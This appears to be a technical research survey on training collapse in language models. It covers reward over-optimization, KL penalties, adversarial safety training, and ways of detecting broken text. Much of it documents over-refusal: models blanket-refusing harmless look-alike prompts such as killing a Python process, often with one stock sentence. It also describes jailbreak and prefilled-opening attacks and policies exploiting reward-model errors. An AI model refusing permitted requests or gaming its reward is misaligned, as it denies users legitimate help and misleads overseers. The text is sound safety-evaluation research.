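The KL penalty has the most direct evidence. Ziegler and colleagues found that a policy trained without it wrote nonsense. When they included the penalty, people preferred the trained model's positive continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Runs with the same penalty weight, β, sometimes ended at very different KL divergences, so in some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically, raising it by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when it was below. Lambert writes that most developers now use a fixed β.

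Gao and colleagues found that the penalty let the policy reach a higher learned reward at a given KL divergence but did not improve the true reward at that divergence. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, much like ending training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. It is compatible with the earlier result, since stopping early keeps a policy away from nonsense.

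A penalty can also backfire if the estimate of the KL divergence is wrong. To save time, Washbourne and colleagues let one group of processors write answers while another updates the model, so part of a long answer may come from an older version. In stress tests, they penalized each token by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the current model and its probability under the version that wrote it. For text from an older version, this penalty is negative on average, so subtracting it adds reward. Longer answers received more of this extra reward, and their length grew out of control without any gain in the task. The released model's training used no KL penalty in the reward.

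#### Pretraining text

Another restraint is to mix ordinary text into the training. Lambert gives the formula, which adds

γ × average ln p(text)

to the objective, where the text comes from the data used in pretraining and γ sets its weight. OpenAI used this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to repair losses on public language benchmarks. That is evidence about lost skills more than about repetition. Human text almost never contains a sentence twenty times in a row, so it gives a model little practice at leaving a loop that the model has entered by itself.

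Reinforcement learning may need less restraint than other fine-tuning, because the policy learns from text it was already likely to write. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to follow directions through city streets. The researchers then changed the commands from compass directions to left and right. Accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning, but fell to 1.3% with imitation of examples. The experiment measured navigation rather than coherent language, but it suggests why a run without a KL penalty can avoid collapse.

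#### Clipping

Clipping limits how fast the policy changes, but the total change can still be large because each batch starts from the latest policy. If each of thirteen batches raised a token's probability by the 20% limit, the token would become more than ten times as likely. Still, Gao and colleagues noticed that PPO's built-in limit on each step seemed to reduce over-optimization more than an explicit KL penalty did, and they could not explain why.

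The usual limits may also contribute to entropy collapse. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Some developers raise only the upper limit, which Lambert describes as a way to encourage exploration. Washbourne and colleagues replaced the ratio limits with a cap of 0.1 on an estimate of the change in probability. A token at 0.01 could then rise to about 0.11 before training excluded it from the update.

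Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 500 tokens is penalized twenty times as much as one in a wrong answer of 10,000. A loop that runs to the length limit therefore receives very little penalty per token. Washbourne and colleagues sum the token losses instead, so the penalty per token no longer depends on the answer's length.

#### Gradient regularization

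Gradient regularization penalizes the size of the gradient, so training favors flat regions, where small changes to the weights make little difference. The mathematical argument for it links flatness to the accuracy of the reward model. According to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026), this argument assumes a frozen reward model, so its guarantees don't cover one that changes during training. The case for gradient regularization also rests more on theory than the case for the KL penalty does.

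#### No reward for degenerate text

The restraints described so far act on the policy's probabilities. ZAYA1-8B's training also checks the generated text for repetition. A program compresses each answer in chunks, using the preceding 1,024 bytes as context, and repetitive text compresses extremely well. If any chunk shrinks to less than 5% of its original size, the whole answer gets zero reward, even if its final result is correct.

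The rule can make training discourage an answer that it would otherwise reinforce. Suppose that 8 of 16 answers are correct and that one of the 8 contains a long loop. ZAYA1-8B's advantage is the reward minus the group mean, divided by the mean. Leaving aside a separate bonus for short answers, the looping answer would have an advantage of +1 without the rule. With the rule, its reward is 0 and its advantage is −1.

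This rule targets text that a KL penalty probably misses, but word salad would still pass because it doesn't compress well. The rule also can't help when every answer in a group loops, because all the rewards are then equal. Washbourne and colleagues measured only the overall benefit of their reinforcement learning, so this rule's contribution is unknown.

The last stage of training, when the model learns to follow instructions, uses a similar gate. A program first checks whether an answer meets the explicit requirements. Answers that fail receive no reward, and only those that pass go to the reward model. This keeps a fluent answer that ignores the instructions from earning a high score. A safety developer could add a check for harmful content at the same point.

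Lambert recommends a simpler rule for answers that run into the length limit. The reward model should score only answers that end properly, and the rest should get a fixed penalty. Reward models give unpredictable scores to text that is cut off, and looping answers almost always get cut off.

### Retraining the reward model

If the policy exploits errors in the reward model, developers can retrain the reward model on human judgments of the policy's new answers. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing the total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × ln k to the true reward. In the earlier illustration, four rounds would raise the true reward at d = 4.48 from 1.79 to 4.28. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues had not tested.

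Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining the reward model can make matters worse. The policy's outputs become the reward model's new training data, and ordinary training ignores that influence. Once the policy finds a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, it produces more of it, so the new data consist mostly of similar answers. A reward model with limited capacity may then fail to correct the error or even reinforce it. They call the result alignment collapse, which is broader than degenerate collapse because it covers any low-quality text with a high reward, including fluent text.

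In a small simulation with a known true reward, the standard policy first moved toward the best answer and then drifted away from it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Using a larger reward model made ordinary retraining work much better, and is a simpler remedy than a new algorithm if the developer has enough compute.

One remedy adds a correction to each answer's score, based on how retraining the reward model on that answer would change the score. In its simplest form, the correction is the reward model's current score minus its score before the last retraining. An answer that fell from 3.0 to 2.2 was probably overrated, so it loses a further amount in proportion to the 0.8 drop.

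The method was tested on Llama-3.2-1B over 500 rounds, with another small language model in place of human judges. A third model then compared the corrected and standard policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the corrected policy won 63.2% of the time when the correction could consult the stand-in judge directly, which real developers can't do for every candidate answer. The version that relied only on changes in the reward model won 54.6%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. That advantage is small, and the comparison does not measure how often either policy's text became degenerate.

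Retraining also depends on the people who supply the new labels. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while they trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, and raters preferred its summaries 71% of the time to those of a model trained only on labels gathered beforehand. But the model had learned mostly to copy whole sentences. Raters still chose its summaries over human-written ones 96% of the time, probably because copying is easy to check for when working quickly. If raters overvalue an answer too, retraining raises its score, and the correction Gauthier and colleagues propose would then reward the policy for writing more of it.

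## How adversarial training collapses into blanket refusal

Adversarial training tends to lower a model's answer rate more than its writing quality. The model drifts toward blanket refusal, often in the same few words.

### Two nested problems

Each training step solves one problem inside another. An inner search finds the change to a harmful request that makes the model most likely to comply, and an outer step trains the model to respond safely to it. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the outer loss as

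−ln p(refusal | changed request) + ln p(harmful answer | changed request)

The first term, the toward loss, falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The second, the away loss, is gradient ascent on the harmful answer.

The inner search can alter the text, the embeddings or the activations. Text consists of separate tokens, so a search over it has to try many candidates. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), which searches over text and saves time by keeping a pool of altered requests and updating only a few at each step. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and an algorithm can adjust those numbers directly in the most damaging direction. Xhonneux and colleagues call this continuous adversarial training. By their count, a full run took 234,000 passes through the model, compared with about 166 million for R2D2.

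Nudged embeddings don't correspond to real words, but much of the protection carried over to text. The success rate of one strong text attack on Mistral-7B fell from 87.5% to 17.5%. Another attack, which rewords the request, still succeeded 77.5% of the time.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations in deeper layers. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), the perturbations only steered the model away from the desired response. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used perturbations that steered the model toward a specific harmful answer, and applied them at four layers.

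### Why a stock refusal is an easy solution

The toward and away losses apply only to harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues always used "Sorry, I can't do that" as the safe answer, so a model that gave this reply to every request would score almost perfectly on these losses, and distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones would not improve its score.

Training on harmful examples can also change how a model responds to harmless prompts. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary safety fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat, without adversarial changes. The gradients from harmful examples resembled one another and lay mostly in a few directions, so their effects accumulated. These gradients were also more similar to the gradient for refusing a harmless prompt that resembled a harmful one than to the gradient for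 answering it.

Take a look-alike such as "How do I kill a Python process?" and let m be the log probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A small training step of size η on harmful examples changes m by about

η × (r − a)·g

where g is the average harmful gradient, r the gradient of the loss for refusing the look-alike and a the gradient of the loss for answering it. In an invented example, g is (2, 0), r is (1, 0.5), a is (0.2, 1) and η is 0.1. Then m rises by 0.16, which makes the refusal 17% likelier relative to the helpful answer, although the step didn't use that prompt. Chen and colleagues' remedy removes the part of each look-alike's gradient that lies in the shared harmful directions. It also trains the model to represent harmful and look-alike prompts differently.

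Harmless wording can also become a cue for refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) argues that models pick up such cues from the harmful prompts in their training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested a related idea by adding a stock refusal sentence to about 51 of 256 training answers, all of them to prompts that contained a chosen keyword. The trained model then complied less often with harmless prompts that contained the keyword.

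Adversarial training sets are especially likely to cause blanket refusal because their requests tend to share one blunt, imperative style. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The model also refused a blunt version of a harmful request but answered a polite one, so the training had taught it to refuse partly based on grammar.

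### What the utility term and the preference loss add

R2D2 and continuous adversarial training both include a utility term, which is ordinary training on harmless conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven harmless examples for each harmful one, but the away loss still tended to dominate, and models stopped answering harmless requests when it became very low. They therefore almost switched off the away term once it fell below a threshold. R2D2's away loss, −ln(1 − p), can't fall below zero, but they found no settings with which it produced a model that was both robust and useful.

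The choice of harmless examples also matters. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) includes 200 XSTest prompts to discourage the model from refusing whenever certain words appear. It also uses the original model to write all the training answers and keeps the trained model close to the original on harmless prompts.

The preference-style version that Xhonneux and colleagues propose, called CAPO, needs no harmless data. As in DPO, let A be the change in the refusal's log probability relative to the reference model and B the change for the harmful answer. The reference model sees the unaltered request. The loss is

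(A − B − 1/(2β))²

With β at 0.25, the loss is lowest when A − B is 2. At that gap, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is about 7.4 times what it was in the reference model. A wider gap raises the loss, which limits how far training widens it, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. This limit matters because Gemma's MMLU score dropped to about 25%, the level of guessing, as β approached zero and the target gap became very large.

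Xhonneux and colleagues credit an implicit KL penalty with preventing blanket refusal. The loss still covers only harmful requests, so the penalty protects responses to harmless ones indirectly, by limiting further changes to the weights.

### What the 2024 tests found and missed

HarmBench reported that its R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for a similar model, and took this as a sign that general performance had survived. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed a gap in the usual tests. Developers normally run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, and a model may refuse far less without it. They restored the template and counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions:

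| Model | R2D2 | Toward, away and utility losses | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 308 | 217 | |
| Mistral-7B | | 20 | |
| Phi-3-mini | | 20 | 2 |
| Gemma-2B | | 5 | 0 |

The preference loss looks far better than R2D2, but the two were tested on different models, and Phi-3 and Gemma refused little under either loss. Comparisons within one model don't isolate the effect of the loss either, because perturbation size, training length and the use of harmless data also differed.

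MMLU also understates the problem. The R2D2 model refused 308 of the MMLU questions, or 5.4%, but answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests written in the blunt style of the training data. On those requests, Phi-3 answered 65% after training with the utility term and 90% after training with the preference loss.

Results for latent adversarial training show a similar discrepancy. Sheshadri and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock refusal phrases, and reported that their Llama-3-8B model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that the released model complied with 52.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 80.0% for the original model. It classes 115 of the released model's 117 refusals as indirect, and a phrase search could easily miss refusals of this kind. The two papers also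 used different prompts, so the counting method may explain only part of the gap.

### More varied attacks, one refusal

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, address a different weakness, which is that a model trained on a small, fixed set of harmful prompts may comply when a request is translated or put in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), draws varied prompts from a diffusion language model, which can generate prompts as well as answers, and then makes small changes to their embeddings. A KL penalty on harmless conversations is meant to prevent "degenerate solutions".

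Adversarial training cut Llama-3-8B's failure rate on 100 kinds of harmful request from 100% to 36%, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. A request counted as a failure if any of five attacks succeeded. But the model's compliance with harmless requests in XSTest also fell, from 66.0% to 46.4%, while its MMLU score barely moved. The variety of prompts doesn't seem to have caused this drop in compliance. Raising the number of prompts per harmful behavior from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed near 40%.

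Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 answers to harmful requests from the released Qwen2.5-14B DAT model, and 99.66% were identical. The original model gave 99,699 different answers. On XSTest, the DAT model refused 112 of 250 safe prompts with the single sentence "Sorry, I can't do that."

Training raised the log probability of the model's stock refusal after a harmful request by an average of 4 per token, while lowering that of generic refusals in other words by 45.5. Nearly every other way of refusing became less likely, much as the squeezing effect concentrates probability in DPO.

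### Refusing at the start and recovering later

A model that always opens with a refusal passes ordinary safety tests because these tests don't measure what it would do partway through a harmful answer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore separate safe entry (starting with a refusal) from recovery (returning to safe behavior after a compliant opening).

Suppose a model begins with a certain compliant opening once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise refuses. If it always recovers from that opening and refuses, its refusal rate is 100%, and if it never recovers, the rate is 99.9%. These rates are hard to distinguish in testing, but an attacker who supplies the opening would always fail against the first model and always succeed against the second. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two such models can have exactly the same training loss if training never evaluates them after that opening. The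 proof assumes that the probabilities after each opening can vary independently, but in a real network they depend on shared weights, so training may still affect recovery indirectly.

Adversarial self-distillation trains a model on the openings of its own answers. The model answers an altered harmful request. A frozen copy receives the original request and computes next-token probabilities at every point in that answer. If a judge rates the answer harmful, training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's, which often lead back to a refusal. The method does not use a fixed refusal sentence. A benign anchor applies the same loss to harmless prompts, for which the model and the copy receive the same text.

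If K is the KL divergence between the two copies' continuations after some opening, their chances of recovering differ by at most √(K/2). When K is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. The bound helps only if the frozen copy recovers. Also, the loss used in practice only approximates K.

The table compares the method with DAT. An attack failure again means at least one of five attacks succeeded. The DAT failure rates are higher than those Hu and colleagues reported, mainly because Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran a stronger version of one attack.

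| Model | Attack failures | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 84.0% | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 50.0% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, self-distillation | 14% | 31.2% | 78.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 80.0% | 63.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47% | 42.4% | 63.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-distillation | 8% | 44.0% | 63.3 |

On Qwen, the model trained with self-distillation resisted attacks better than the one trained with DAT but refused more harmless requests. It refused 23 of 25 safe questions about definitions, all of which the original model had answered. Its wording stayed varied, with 99,981 different answers in 100,000 samples, so a check for repeated refusals would not have caught the problem. Some refusals were only partial. In one answer, the model called terminating a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for it.

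The benign anchor greatly reduces blanket refusal but makes the model much less robust to attack. After one round on Llama-3-8B, XSTest compliance was 75.6% with the anchor and zero without it. The model's failure rate under attack was 98% with the anchor and 1% without it, so the more helpful model was still almost undefended. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the original model's refusals, using a separate anchor. XSTest compliance still fell over three rounds, from 40.4% to 6.8% and then 3.6%, so an anchor can evidently slow the collapse into blanket refusal without stopping it. The final model's MMLU score was 63.5, within half a point of the original's.

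In a test of recovery, the Qwen models were given the first few tokens of 59 harmful answers. After eight tokens, explicit refusals had almost disappeared with DAT, while self-distillation kept a substantial share. Self-distillation did not have this advantage on Llama, where explicit refusals made up 16% of continuations with DAT and 6% with self-distillation. The compliance rate on Llama was 9% with both methods.

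### How often the text itself breaks

There is much less evidence that adversarial training leads to repetition or nonsense than that it leads to blanket refusal. The most direct evidence comes from the same recovery test. When the DAT models no longer refused, they mostly produced broken text, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues define as a continuation that stops within eight tokens or repeats more than half of its eight-character strings. One answer began as code and then repeated the Chinese word for "why", and another repeated "RuntimeObject". At eight tokens, neither the original Qwen model nor the self-distilled one produced broken text. But the test forced these openings on the models, so it doesn't show how often DAT models repeat themselves in ordinary use.

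The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Xhonneux and colleagues had to grade one attack's outputs by hand because some were too unlike human text for their classifier. Sheshadri and colleagues found that training became unstable when they combined R2D2 with latent changes, but did not describe the resulting text. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) warns that latent changes that are too strong distort a model's internal representations and may lower the quality of its output.

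## Detecting broken text, and how safety scores misread it

Akhondzadeh and colleagues could count broken replies because they had a definition of broken text. Most safety tests have no such definition and measure only whether a reply is harmful, not whether it makes sense. Accuracy scores don't reliably detect broken text either, since a model can keep its MMLU score while its written answers become incoherent. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

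### Counting repetition

The simplest measures count repetition in the finished text. Here are two invented examples, each twelve words long:

- Looping: "I can help. I can help. I can help. I can help."
- Normal: "I can help you mend the bike if the tire is flat."

The repeated n-gram share is the proportion of n-word sequences that have occurred earlier in the text. When n is 3, each example contains ten sequences. The normal example never repeats a sequence. In the looping example, only "I can help", "can help I" and "help I can" are new, so the share is 7/10.

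The distinct-token ratio is the number of different tokens divided by the total number. If each word counts as one token, the looping text has 3 different tokens out of 12. The normal sentence has 11, because "the" occurs twice.

The compression ratio is the size of the compressed text divided by its original size. A compressor replaces a repeated passage with a short pointer to the earlier copy. The widely used program zlib shrinks the looping text from 47 bytes to 23, but the normal sentence grows from 49 bytes to 52 because it contains little to compress and the file format adds a few bytes.

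| Measure | Normal sentence | Loop, 4 copies | Loop, 40 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated three-word share | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Distinct-token ratio | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Compression ratio | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

A high value is a bad sign in the first row, and a low value is a bad sign in the other two. The coverage measure that Lee and colleagues use is of the same kind. None of these measures can detect the loop before it appears in the text.

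Like the coverage measure, the three scores in the table miss word salad and one-sentence refusals, because both can occur without repetition within a reply.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* uses a variant that measures how evenly a text's two-word and three-word sequences are distributed. The measure is the entropy of the sequences in the text, not of the model's next-token probabilities. For three-word sequences, the looping example has an entropy of 1.09 and the normal one 2.30. The paper applies this measure to answers to 500 ordinary instructions, which is sensible because a model can loop on prompts unrelated to the safety training.

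A repetition check still needs a cutoff. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) call a reply degenerate when more than half of its three-word sequences repeat, as they do in the looping example. They studied whether a method for running models faster also weakens the models' refusals. They judged harmfulness with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that only sorts replies into safe and harmful, so the repetition check covers a failure that the classifier has no label for.

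### Why perplexity can miss a loop

Perplexity is a common measure of how natural a text is. It is e raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Nonsense should have high perplexity because each word is hard to predict.

A loop, by contrast, lowers perplexity. Suppose a reply starts with 20 ordinary tokens, at an average loss of 3, and then repeats itself for 180 tokens, each with a probability of 0.997, the level that Chen and Wang measured after many repetitions. The perplexity is about 20 for the first 20 tokens but 1.4 for the whole reply, so a filter that rejects text with high perplexity would accept it.

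Measuring perplexity with a healthy reference model helps detect word salad, because that model assigns the text low probability even if the damaged model that wrote it does not. It doesn't help much with loops, since healthy models also assign high probability to a repeated phrase continuing. A repetition count can catch loops, so it makes sense to use both measures.

A filter could also flag text with very low perplexity, but quotations, tables and computer code can be highly predictable too.

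### LoopGuard's combined rule

One way to reduce false alarms is to require several signs at once. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, built a program that interrupts loops by deleting the repetitive part of the stored context that a model uses while writing. To test it, they needed a rule for deciding which outputs were loops. An output counts only if it meets all three of these conditions:

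- its distinct-token ratio is 0.2 or less
- its compression ratio is 0.12 or less
- it runs to at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed

A looping model rarely produces the token that ends a text, so the third condition checks whether that token is missing. This avoids flagging a long list that repeats many words but finishes properly.

In one set of tests, the small model Qwen3-1.7B looped on every prompt designed to cause loops. Its outputs averaged a distinct-token ratio of 0.086 and a compression ratio of 0.064. With LoopGuard running, the averages rose to 0.528 and 0.219, and 1.3% of the outputs still looped. The cutoffs lie well between the two sets of averages, which fits the report by Xu, Wu and colleagues that moderate changes to the cutoffs made little difference.

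The same study gives some evidence against relying on one sign. Before intervening, LoopGuard normally combines the repetition measures with the model's confidence, which also rises during harmless formatting. A version that used only runs of very confident predictions left 35.4% of outputs looping, and 21.2% of its interventions came early in the text, compared with 1.7% for the full program.

The rule is strict, so it misses a lot of broken text. It can't detect word salad, and Xu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their signals may also miss a model that keeps making the same point in different words. The length condition excludes a reply that loops for 300 tokens and then stops. The four-copy example above would meet none of the three conditions. A safety test that caps replies at 512 tokens would need its own cutoffs.

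### Language models as judges of gibberish

The most practical way to catch word salad in thousands of outputs is to use a second language model to check whether each reply makes sense.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to give each reply one of five labels: safe and coherent, harmful, no clear refusal, gibberish, or a mixture of gibberish and harmful content. The gibberish label covers random words, broken grammar, repetitive nonsense, and sentences cut off before they form a coherent thought.

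Two of the tested models were Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Each answered 90 prompts about safety and security 100 times, at a temperature of zero. Gemma produced no gibberish, but GPT-OSS produced it in 6.1% of replies. The gap between the two models depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Counted as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
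| Also replies with no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS does better each time, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of 11 to a factor of 2.5 when gibberish is counted. These are ordinary released models, so the result shows how much the scoring rule matters but provides no evidence about collapse from safety training.

The 6.1% figure is also uncertain. A reply that hits the length limit may end mid-sentence, and the judge's instructions could lead it to label such a reply gibberish. Broadwater hand-checked 100 randomly chosen judgments out of more than 72,000, and a sample that small probably contained only a few broken replies.

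*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* gives its judge the easier task of comparing the quality of the original and unlearned models' answers to each of 100 ordinary instructions. This accounts for any faults the original model already had. It also catches damage less severe than gibberish, but a low score alone doesn't show whether the unlearned model was incoherent or just less helpful.

Neither kind of judge can detect blanket refusal from one reply, because "I can't help with that" is a coherent sentence. Detecting it requires comparing replies across prompts, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues did.

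### When a loop metric measures length

The repetition scores in the table depend on text length. Four copies and forty copies of "I can help" are equally repetitive in any ordinary sense, but every score is worse for the longer text. The distinct-token ratio also falls with length in normal text, because common words recur. It is 0.92 for the sentence about the bike, but averaged about 0.5 over some 1,400 tokens for the outputs that LoopGuard kept mostly free of loops.

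Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, ran into this problem when they fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek. They had concluded that fine-tuning made a model loop 29 times less, but it also shortened the reasoning. In one comparison, the median fell from 1,010 words to 150.

They tried three definitions of looping, and all three tracked length. Repetitions per token had a correlation with length of 0.44 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Repetition within a fixed window of text had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.95 in models whose reasoning was shorter than the window. They withdrew the claim about looping and now discard or redefine any behavioral measure whose correlation with length is 0.6 or more.

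Some loop measures may still be useful despite correlating with length. Looping makes responses longer, so even a good loop detector should correlate with length to some degree. For the same reason, dividing by length doesn't solve the problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend comparisons that hold length constant by design, and they replaced their loop measures with one that compares the length of each model's reasoning with the median for the same question. On questions that at least 80% of the models answered correctly, the original model's reasoning was at least three times the median length 98.0% of the time, compared with between 0.2% and 12% of the time for the fine-tuned models. This measure detects unnecessary length but doesn't identify what the extra text contains.

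Safety training is especially likely to cause this confusion. Refusals are short, so a model that learns to refuse more often will seem to loop less, even if its longer answers are as repetitive as before. A fairer comparison with the reference model would use the same length of text from every reply and leave out replies shorter than that. The share of replies left out belongs in the results too, because a sharp rise could indicate blanket refusal.

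#### Repetition that does useful work

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also tried to remove the loops with a repetition penalty, a decoding rule that lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. The penalty suppressed loops in both models, but accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points in the original model and 9.7 in the fine-tuned one. They conclude that the original model loops when it has no more content to generate, while the fine-tuned model's reasoning depends on the passages it repeats.

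Some repetition plausibly helps, since a model working through a calculation may need to restate a number or a condition before using it. But the drop is weaker evidence of this than its size suggests, because a repetition penalty acts on every repeated token, not only those in loops. The fine-tuned model reasons in Greek, which takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in these models. Its words are therefore split into smaller fragments that probably recur more often, so the penalty may have damaged ordinary Greek spelling as well as the useful repetition.

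A high repetition score isn't enough to show that a reasoning model has collapsed. A tester should also check whether the model reaches an answer and whether the answer is right.

### Pseudo-detoxification

In pseudo-detoxification, a model's measured harmfulness falls because its output is broken, not because it has learned to behave safely. The most direct evidence comes from *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

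The study is about model editing, which is closely related to fine-tuning. An edit typically uses a single example and changes a chosen part of the network, while safety fine-tuning uses many examples. But both change the weights in small steps that make a safe answer more likely, and in both, the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the weights move.

Dong and colleagues mainly tested DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), an editing method designed to make models less harmful. It compares the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe text to find where to edit, then adjusts the weights there. They applied it to six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 50 test items that each combine a harmful question with a prompt meant to get past the model's refusals. The learning rate was 0.0005, and each edit took 10 steps.

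Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then classified every reply as safe or unsafe, and a separate detector checked for severe repetition, such as one token dominating the reply, repeated phrases covering much of it, or near-identical tokens filling the end. Dong and colleagues had also tried GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku as safety judges, but these often declined to assess harmful material.

After editing, the models gave almost no unsafe replies, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing except repetition. The method still counted as a success by the usual measure, the share of attacks that get a safe reply. In the paper's example of a broken reply, a model asked how to hack a cash machine answers "Car. Car. Car. Car." Of the six models, only Qwen2-7B gave safe replies without noticeable repetition.

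#### Stronger edits and more repetition

To test whether the settings caused the problem, Dong and colleagues tried five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 and between 1 and 15 steps. Stronger edits generally gave fewer unsafe replies and more repetition. With Mistral-7B, high learning rates removed almost all unsafe replies but made the text highly repetitive. At low rates, unsafe replies fell gradually while repetition increased, and the improvement levelled off before the model was safe.

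Most of the other models behaved similarly. Qwen2-7B was an exception under DINM, but it also began to repeat itself when edited with FT-M, a method closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Its good result therefore depended on the combination of model and method.

#### Counting repetition as a failure

The proposed remedy is to count both unsafe and repetitive replies as failures. Suppose 2 of 50 replies are unsafe, 45 are repetitive and 3 are proper refusals. The usual safety score is 96%, because 48 replies are not unsafe. The combined count is 47 failures out of 50.

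The new count also changes which settings look best. Dong and colleagues used it to choose the learning rate and number of steps for the rest of their experiments. They used a tenth of the earlier learning rate and 2 steps for Mistral-7B, but kept the earlier rate and used 13 steps for Qwen2-7B. A developer who had tuned Mistral-7B for the fewest unsafe replies would have chosen much stronger edits and broken the model.

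Careful tuning on single edits didn't make the models safe to edit repeatedly. Dong and colleagues applied ten edits in a row to each model and tested it on all ten harmful prompts after each edit. Failures fell steadily only in Llama2-7B. Repetition rose substantially in Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. Ministral-8B stayed coherent but gave more unsafe replies, and Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits.

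The study is small, and the exact rates of repetition shouldn't carry over to safety fine-tuning, where a varied dataset makes it harder for one example to dominate. The detector catches only extreme repetition, so word salad would still count as success. Human annotators agreed with the safety judge on 95% to 98% of replies, but they checked only Qwen2-7B, the model with the least broken text, so their agreement is little evidence that the judge is reliable on nonsense. However, the scoring error doesn't depend on the training method and can occur in any test that counts only unsafe replies.

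Such tests are still in use. For harmful requests, *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) has its judge answer "yes" if the reply provides harmful help and "no" if it refuses, redirects or is too vague. A string of repeated words fits neither description well, but a judge following these instructions would presumably answer "no", and the model would get credit for a safe reply.

### Broken text that counts as unsafe

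Other tests wrongly score broken text as unsafe. A keyword judge described in *Style Over Substance* (2026) marks a reply as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" and as unsafe if it doesn't. It would mark "Car. Car. Car. Car." as unsafe because the text contains no such phrase.

Language models used as safety judges can make this mistake too. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, collected 50 broken outputs from models that had received brief extra training just before answering. Many outputs repeated the request or an agreeable opening sentence, and none contained harmful information. Their safety judge, Llama 3 70B, labeled all 50 unsafe. The researchers suggest the judge reacted to openings such as "Sure, here is", which sound like the start of a harmful answer.

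When they added the 50 outputs to 300 replies with human labels, the judge's accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. They then tried two ways of screening out broken text before the safety judgment. A set of simple rules that checked for repetition, copied prompts and low word variety caught 45 of the 50. The other 5 were neatly formatted replies with blank placeholders where the content should have been.

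A language model asked to judge validity caught all 50. At first it also rejected real answers that the test had cut off at 150 tokens, which is also a risk with Broadwater's definition of gibberish. When told that replies might be cut off, it reached an overall accuracy of 92.3%. Without screening, the safety judge overstated the success rate of attacks by up to 13 percentage points.

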